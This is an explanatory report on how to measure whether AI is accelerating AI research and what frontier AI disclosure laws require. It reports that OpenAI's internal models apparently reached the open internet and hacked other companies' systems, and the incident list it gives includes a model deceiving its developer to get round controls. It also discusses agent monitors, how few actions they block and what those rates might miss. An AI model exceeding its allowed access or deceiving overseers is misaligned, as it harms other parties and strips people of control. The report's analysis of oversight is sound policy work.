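AI judges can greatly overrate the work of AI agents. The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete paid freelance projects, such as floor plans and animations, to a standard that a client would accept. Its developers tried replacing human evaluators with an AI judge. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the judge's score was almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Claude Opus 4.8, though it ranked the models in the right order. The scores were wrong partly because judging a design properly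 meant opening it in professional software, which AI agents handle badly.

If Claude had overstated its own leading role by a factor of two and a half, the true August figure would be about 10 per cent, still a big increase from under 1 per cent. A constant bias could not have produced that increase, but a changing one might have, for instance if Anthropic rated the August records with a newer model that tended to rate Claude's role more highly. The company could test for this by having one model rate both months' records and asking people to check a random sample. With a sample of 200, the typical error in a share of 26 per cent would be about 3 percentage points.

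It is also unclear what "a quarter of the research" means. If the index counted tasks, the share could rise without AI taking over anything people used to do. Suppose people lead 99 tasks and Claude leads one. A few months later people still lead the same 99, but Claude also leads 34 small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, which brings its share to 35 tasks out of 134, or 26 per cent. An index weighted by the value of each task would barely move, but somebody would have to decide what each task was worth.

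Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce the index with outside validation. If several companies used the same raters and the same definition of a task, an assessor could check whether progress had sped up most where AI led the most work. One company's index records how the work gets done, and the pace of progress could stay the same even as the index changes.

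Anthropic published oversight figures with the index. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 out of more than a billion. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person.

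A low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most of their misbehavior. If the monitor caught half of all harmful decisions and blocked nothing harmless, the agents made about 42,000 harmful decisions in August. If it caught a tenth, they made about 210,000. The sabotage tests in the table measure what share of test attempts the monitor catches, because the testers know how many attempts they told the AI to make.

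### The training-code task and other tests of ability

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The faster code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

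The 52-fold speedup is a poor guide to how much faster Anthropic can train its own models, as the company points out, because the possible gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Training code that good engineers have worked on for years may have very little left to save. Multiples can also exaggerate the later gains. If the original code takes 52 minutes to run, Opus 4's version takes about 17, the researcher's takes 13 and Mythos Preview's takes one. Opus 4 therefore saved about 35 minutes, and Mythos Preview saved about 16 more.

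The task allows a fair comparison between models because the code and the checks stay the same. In eleven months, Claude's results went from worse than a skilled researcher's to far better, on a problem where someone else had set the goal and a computer could measure success. This makes research automation a more plausible cause of faster progress, but it doesn't show that automation was the cause.

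Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked out 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

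The researcher was easy to beat in these cases. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A model with these two success rates would beat the researcher about 42 per cent of the time if a working day contained equal numbers of both kinds of case. Anthropic uses the test mainly to compare models with one another, and the test is better suited to that than to comparing models with people.

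OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

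The amount of human help changes what a success rate means. Suppose agents succeed at 60 out of 100 tasks but need help with 35 of those 60. Only the other 25 count as evidence that the agents could work alone. Measuring how much time the agents save also requires recording how long the help took. A five-minute correction hardly reduces the saving on an eight-hour task, but three hours of repairs might remove much of it.

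Outside tests show weaker results for AI working alone. Epoch AI built a set of tests from its staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average by the standards that Epoch AI applies to human work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. These results count against the idea that AI already runs the research alone, but they are weak evidence about how much it speeds up the people it assists.

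### Why self-reported uplift misleads

Asking researchers is the simplest way to measure how much AI speeds up research, but they may overestimate the effect. Each researcher has to compare her week with an imaginary week without AI. She remembers how quickly the code appeared and may forget the time she spent checking it.

In METR's 2025 trial of software developers, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If researchers made the same proportional error and reported working four times as fast with AI, they would actually be working about 2.7 times as fast. The error may differ with newer tools and different work.

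*We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR repeated the experiment with later tools and found signs of a speedup, but also a new problem. Tasks with AI took 18 per cent less time for developers who had taken part in the earlier trial (with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and 4 per cent less time for newly recruited developers (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

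Those estimates are probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks, so the trial mainly measured tasks where it would have helped less. Some developers also refused to take part if it meant working without AI. By 2026, a voluntary trial was likely to understate the benefit of AI, while a survey was likely to overstate it.

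Better questions can remove some of the error in surveys, such as counting gains on work that staff would never have done by hand. In March 2026, the Anthropic poll that produced the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview asked 130 research staff how much more they produced than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

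In reviewing an earlier Anthropic survey, METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Chan and colleagues add that the bias in these answers can change over time. Staff may overrate a tool while it is new, then underrate it once they expect more of it. A researcher who no longer thinks of debugging as part of her job may not report the hours AI saves her on it. A rising average in repeated surveys can therefore reflect changing expectations as well as better tools.

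Surveys are more useful for comparing teams. If the people who train models report much larger gains than those who study safety, the difference is informative as long as both teams exaggerate about equally.

### An experiment with random access to AI

A company could measure AI's contribution more directly by varying which researchers can use it. Chan and colleagues propose trials in which people alone, AI alone and mixed teams attempt the same research tasks. To find the cause of an acceleration, the company could extend this idea to its real projects, randomly assigning comparable ones to researchers with current AI, AI from a year earlier or no AI. Every project would get the same compute, and people who did not know the assignments would judge the results.

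One good way to measure a project's success is by how much it reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Suppose projects reduce it by an average of 4 per cent without AI, 5 per cent with older AI and 8 per cent with current AI. Current AI then makes such research twice as productive per unit of compute as no AI, and 1.6 times as productive as older AI. If the company's pace has risen to 1.9 times what it was when everyone used the older AI, better AI would account for a factor of 1.6 and everything else for a factor of about 1.2.

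This conclusion depends on random assignment. Without it, the best researchers might adopt new tools first, or teams might use AI on the easiest projects. With enough projects, random assignment spreads differences in researcher skill and project difficulty evenly across the groups.

The experiment needs many projects because research results vary so much. Suppose the standard deviation of the results equals their average, and the company wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half the average. A standard rule gives 16 × (standard deviation / difference)² projects for each group, which is 16 × 2², or 64. Three groups need 192 projects. If each project takes two researchers four weeks, the experiment takes 1,536 person-weeks, or about 33 years of work for one person.

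That is about 3 per cent of a year's labour for a company with 1,000 researchers, and most of it would not be wasted, since the company wants the projects done. If a project without AI counts as one unit of progress, then with the numbers in the example, 192 projects with current AI would yield 384 units. The experiment would yield 272, about 29 per cent less, so the company would lose roughly 1 per cent of its annual progress.

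Getting the researchers to cooperate would be harder. The developers in METR's study avoided working without AI even when METR paid them, and researchers racing rival companies would have more reason to avoid it. People who have relied on AI for two years may also be out of practice at working without it. A group without AI in 2026 might therefore work more slowly than the same people did in 2023, which would make AI look more useful than it has been. The group with older AI is therefore a better comparison, although its members might resent the older model or use it carelessly.

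The company could reduce these difficulties by delaying access instead of removing it. When a new internal model was ready, a random half of the teams would get it immediately and the rest six weeks later. Nobody would have to work without AI. But six weeks may be too short for a team to learn to use the model well or for a research project to produce a result.

Either version would miss some of AI's effects. Researchers without AI would still use shared code that agents had improved, so the difference between the groups would understate AI's effect. The company would also choose the projects before the experiment began, so the experiment would miss any help AI gives in deciding what is worth studying. On the other hand, a single faster team can get its code reviewed promptly. If every team sped up at once, they would all wait for the same reviewers, and the company would gain less than the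 experiment suggested.

The experiment would also be limited to small projects, because no company can repeat its largest training run 64 times. The company would have to test at least a random sample of each group's improvements at a larger scale to see whether they held up.

### Which measurements separate the explanations

The table shows what an observer should see on six indicators under each of four explanations for a company's faster progress. Each column assumes that only one explanation is true.

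| Indicator | AI-driven acceleration | More compute | One new method | Measurement error | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency at fixed compute | Keeps improving faster | Improves at the old rate | Improves sharply once | Improves at the old rate | AI or a new method from compute or error |
| Output per researcher | Rises | Rises | May rise | Stays on trend | Error from the rest, weakly |
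| Persistence over several model generations | Lasts | Lasts while compute grows faster | Fades | Random error fades, steady drift lasts | AI or compute from a new method or random error |
| Agreement across companies | Strongest where AI does most of the research | Follows each company's compute | Spreads as rivals copy the method | Varies with the test | AI from a new method, if companies differ in their use of AI |
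| Scores on new private tests | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains in the skills affected | Gain disappears | Error from the other three |
| Random access to AI | Current AI helps a lot | Groups differ little | Groups differ little | Groups differ little | AI from the other three |

Only the experiment can distinguish AI-driven acceleration from all three alternatives by itself. Efficiency and persistence can do so together, because efficiency is evidence against more compute and most measurement error, and persistence is evidence against a single new method. A series of human discoveries could still produce both signs. Output per researcher is much less useful, because extra processors also let each person run more experiments, and the counts of code and papers that companies use to measure output are themselves flawed.

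Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the level predicted by the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's best model scored almost the same. With two companies above the old trend, the result is less likely to reflect a quirk in one company's testing. But the agreement hardly helps to identify the cause, because both companies use AI heavily in their research, buy chips as fast as they can, and can learn methods from each other.

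Bogaart and colleagues also report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A steady growth rate is a poor explanation for a sudden change in the pace of progress, although one company could have obtained a larger share of the new chips or moved more of them from serving customers to research.

An observer can sometimes isolate the effect of a single new method by comparing models that use it with models that don't. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models have gained 14 index points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. If a future speedup came from one method, models that lacked it should stay near their old trend. This comparison works only while companies still build models without the method, and they soon build very few once it proves effective.

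### Combining the indicators

An observer can combine indicators by estimating each one's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the indicator is if AI caused the acceleration than if something else did. Suppose she starts with odds of 1 to 4 that AI was the main cause, a probability of 20 per cent. She then finds that efficiency at fixed compute has improved faster, which she considers three times as likely if AI was the cause. The odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43 per cent. She also finds that the faster pace has lasted for several model generations, which she considers four times as likely if AI was the cause. The odds become 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

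She can multiply the ratios only if the signs are independent, meaning that under either explanation, one sign does not make the other more likely. In an example with 100 accelerations caused by AI and 100 with other causes, the efficiency sign appears in 60 of the AI cases and 20 of the others, and the persistence sign appears in 80 of the AI cases and 20 of the others. If the signs are independent, both appear in 48 of the AI cases and 4 of the others, which gives the combined ratio of 12.

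Now suppose she calculated both signs from the same benchmark scores. If the company had been tuning its models to those benchmarks more heavily every month, its methods would look more efficient and the faster pace would seem to last. In the extreme case, the persistence sign appears whenever the efficiency sign does. Both then appear together in 60 of the AI cases and 20 of the others, a ratio of only 3. The odds stay at 3 to 4 because the persistence sign adds no information.

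Several of Anthropic's measures could share the same error because they rely on Claude's judgment. Claude rates the automation index, judges the researchers' next steps and decides whether coding sessions succeeded, so if it grades too generously, all three could rise. Staff surveys avoid that problem, but the staff's impressions come from the same tools. An experiment with human graders and an efficiency comparison on an outside group's private tests would share many fewer sources of error, though Anthropic would still have to give both sets of testers access to its unreleased models and methods.

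## What AI companies must disclose about research automation

METR could examine Anthropic's records only because Anthropic invited it. A company that refuses such an assessment still has legal reporting duties, a few of which cover models it has not released. As of December 2026, these duties come from California and European Union law. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three state laws requires a company to report how fast its models are improving or how much of its research is done by AI.

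### What California and the EU already require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to companies that train a "frontier model", meaning one whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because this definition depends on training rather than release, it includes models used only inside the company. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

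California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the full law). The framework must cover risks from the company's own use of its models and how the company reviews those risks before using a model extensively internally. Readers learn the company's procedures from the framework, but not how capable its newest model is.

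A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

The public gets details of a particular model only when the company deploys it and must publish a transparency report. For a large developer, the report includes summaries of its risk assessments. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A company could therefore give METR access to an internal model for testing without publishing a report.

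Finally, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. The law recognises four kinds:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

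The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A provider whose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But the Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before they reach the market, and a recital, which guides interpretation, also excludes some purely internal uses.

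The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when identifying risks. The main report on a model is due when the company puts the model on the market, so a model that is never released may never get one. Chan and colleagues find the code's reporting rules inadequate, along with those in California's and New York's laws.

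### What changes in 2027 and 2028

Amendments signed in March 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires companies to send the same quarterly summaries of internal risk to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Companies need that office's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas in California they can choose their own. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

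The New York office may also consider adding reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to ask for measures of research automation without a new law.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires. The requirement for a basic disclosure statement and the protection of staff who report concerns start on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework and the audits start a year later.

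The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, also requires quarterly summaries of internal risk. It gives no separate start date for them, so they probably begin with the rest of the law in January 2027. Auditors get access to unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the company. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

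Davis Wright Tremaine says the three laws together form a de facto national standard, because companies will deploy and operate their models in all three states. This is convincing for models on sale, but an internal model that a company trains and uses only in California might fall outside New York's law, which applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

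### A company that doubles its pace and releases nothing

Suppose a large developer's internal progress doubles on 1 January 2027, from 15 index points a year to 30. The company releases no model that year and discloses only what the law requires. If it finishes a new model every ten weeks, the company itself will need about five months of scores to be reasonably sure that the pace has changed.

| Duty | Who receives the information | What it would reveal |
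|---|---|---|
| Published framework (California, New York) | Public | Procedures only, unless the company changes them |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | Public | Nothing, because the company deploys no model |
| Quarterly summary of internal risk (all three states) | State agency, in confidence | Possibly the faster pace, from about mid-2027 |
| Incident report (all three states) | State agency, in confidence | Nothing, unless one of the listed incidents occurs |
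| Notice of a large model (EU) | European Commission | At most, that the model exists |
| Yearly audit (Illinois) | Auditor, then the public in redacted form | Possibly a breach of the company's own rules, in 2028 or later |

Of these duties, only the quarterly summary is likely to alert a regulator to the change within the year, and even that depends on how the company assesses risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. A company would have reason to report the pace of its research if it believed that faster research made escape more likely, but it could honestly leave the pace out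 if it believed its controls were keeping up.

Even if the company reported the doubling, the public might not learn of it. California's two yearly reports cover incidents and staff complaints, but not the internal risk summaries. New York's yearly report can include any information the office considers relevant to safety. Its first edition is due in January 2028, a year after the doubling began. The public could learn of the doubling then if the office chose to mention it and could do so without exposing trade secrets.

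Incident reports would not reveal an acceleration that harmed nobody, and they can also omit serious failures of control. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

A company's own framework could fill part of the gap, because California can fine a large developer for breaking it. A framework with a threshold like Anthropic's might promise a public report whenever progress doubled, and failing to publish one would then be a violation. But the law does not require a company to include such a threshold, and a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the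 smallest company that counts as large.

Better research methods could even leave new models outside the law. Suppose a company's best model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and its methods become nine times as efficient in a year. An equally capable model would then take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold. Most companies would use the saved compute to train a stronger model and stay above the threshold, but a compute threshold is poorly suited to progress that comes from needing less compute. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

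### Staff who report concerns

Employees would know about the doubling long before an auditor did. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with power over them or the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

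These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models may be the first to notice the acceleration but not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a violation, but doubling the pace of research is not in itself a violation, and neither is staying silent about it. The new law also does not list journalists among the people staff may safely speak to.

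New York's legislature removed the RAISE Act's protections for staff before the act became final, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would protect staff nationwide who report security weaknesses or dangers to the public.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter claiming, among other things, that those companies were close to fully automating AI research. They asked the US government to support international efforts to develop ways of pacing that work. The Institute for Progress points out that the letter did not specifically justify its claims. Stronger whistleblower protection would help most if it let such employees show a regulator the test scores and internal forecasts behind their fears.

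### Proposals for more visibility

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, states that "No systematic reporting exists from frontier labs to leading hardware vendors" on how much of the research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. This most plausibly means that nobody in the industry, from AI companies to chip makers, reports these things systematically, though it could also mean that AI companies don't report them to chip makers. Anthropic and OpenAI do publish some figures, but each company chooses what to measure and when to release the results.

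Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory and standardised. Companies would send them to governments and outside auditors. The reports would help officials estimate whether an intelligence explosion was likely, detect the start of one, and see how each company decides to give its AI researchers more freedom. Many of the figures would resemble the fourteen metrics from the March paper.

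In the test case, a regulator that received internal scores every quarter could notice the doubling after five to eight months, because the scores would take about five months to show it and the next report could be up to three months away. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. An inspector who saw each score as it arrived would not have to wait for the report, and might see earlier signs of the change in the company's forecasts or plans. Chan and colleagues think the strictest rules are most justified for companies whose systems are among the best at AI research or pass a set level of ability.

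The Institute for Progress recommends that companies publish even more, but voluntarily. Its list includes the difference in performance between a company's internal and public models, which would directly expose the company in the test case. It also includes human review of AI's work, compute used for experiments that AI designed, and the causes of recent progress. The institute would limit legal requirements to risk management, incidents, protection for staff and the documents that describe how a model should behave. This would spare companies from having to report another set of figures, but a company that wanted to hide an acceleration could decline to publish them.

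The institute also recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI, at least $84 million a year and the power to place its staff inside AI companies. The government would then have people who could interpret confidential figures, but they could work inside the companies only if the companies admitted them.

Bills in Congress would go further than the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential summaries of internal risk for the Department of Commerce, so its effect in the test case would resemble California's. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, addresses research automation more directly. It would require a report on an internal model that had shown, "when unprompted", that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. A company whose staff direct the model's work might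 argue that the model had never done this unprompted, even if its work had doubled the pace of research.

### Voluntary access and the White House accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators, who would work inside the company instead of visiting for a single assessment. The news agency ANI reported that month that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match this. The value of these two companies' promises depends on the terms of access. An evaluator who saw every internal model and could publish its pace of improvement would reveal the doubling in the test case within months, but might not if the company chose which models the evaluator saw or had to approve publication.

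METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed how much outsiders can learn from access to a company. But if a company's AI research sped up a month after the assessors left, the next assessment could be a long time away.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to a September Associated Press report, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could discover a hidden acceleration if the company asked for an audit of its internal research, but an auditor can check that controls exist without measuring how fast the models improve.

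### Confidential or public reports

Public reports could help rivals go faster, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for its redactions. They could also show foreign intelligence services which company to target. A government or an auditor can see more than the public without creating most of these risks, and under the state laws, only officials who need the internal summaries can see them.

The Institute for Progress considers the commercial and geopolitical risks of disclosing most of the information on its list manageable. It argues that leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical measures, so publishing them would not change the balance between the two countries' companies. It makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies do not know about. The exception is sensible, but officials would have to rely on the company,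 or on very good experts of their own, to identify which results it covers.

Confidential reports help only if someone reads them critically. The laws in all three states require officials to review incident reports, but none explicitly requires them to review the summaries of internal risk. California sends the summaries to an emergency agency and New York to a financial regulator, and both may need to hire people who can judge claims about AI research. Even METR's specialists disagreed about Anthropic's evidence. If only one agency sees the figures, nobody else can catch its mistakes.

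A company could publish the size of its lead without describing its methods. Suppose the company in the test case released its best model just before its pace doubled, then reported every quarter how far its best internal model led that one. After three months the lead would be 7.5 points, compared with 3.75 at the old pace. Nobody could draw a firm conclusion from that gap, because the difference between two scores has a typical error of 2.8 points. After six months the lead would be 15 points instead of 7.5. That gap is 2.7 times the typical error, so outsiders would have good evidence that something had changed. They would need several more quarters to tell an acceleration from a one-off jump.

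Rivals would learn from these figures that they were falling behind, but not how to catch up. An auditor with access to the models would have to confirm the scores, because the company could otherwise leave its best model out of the comparison. The auditor could also examine the company's records of compute, staff and AI use in confidence, and publish an estimate of what had caused the change, with a margin of error and any disagreement among the auditor's experts.
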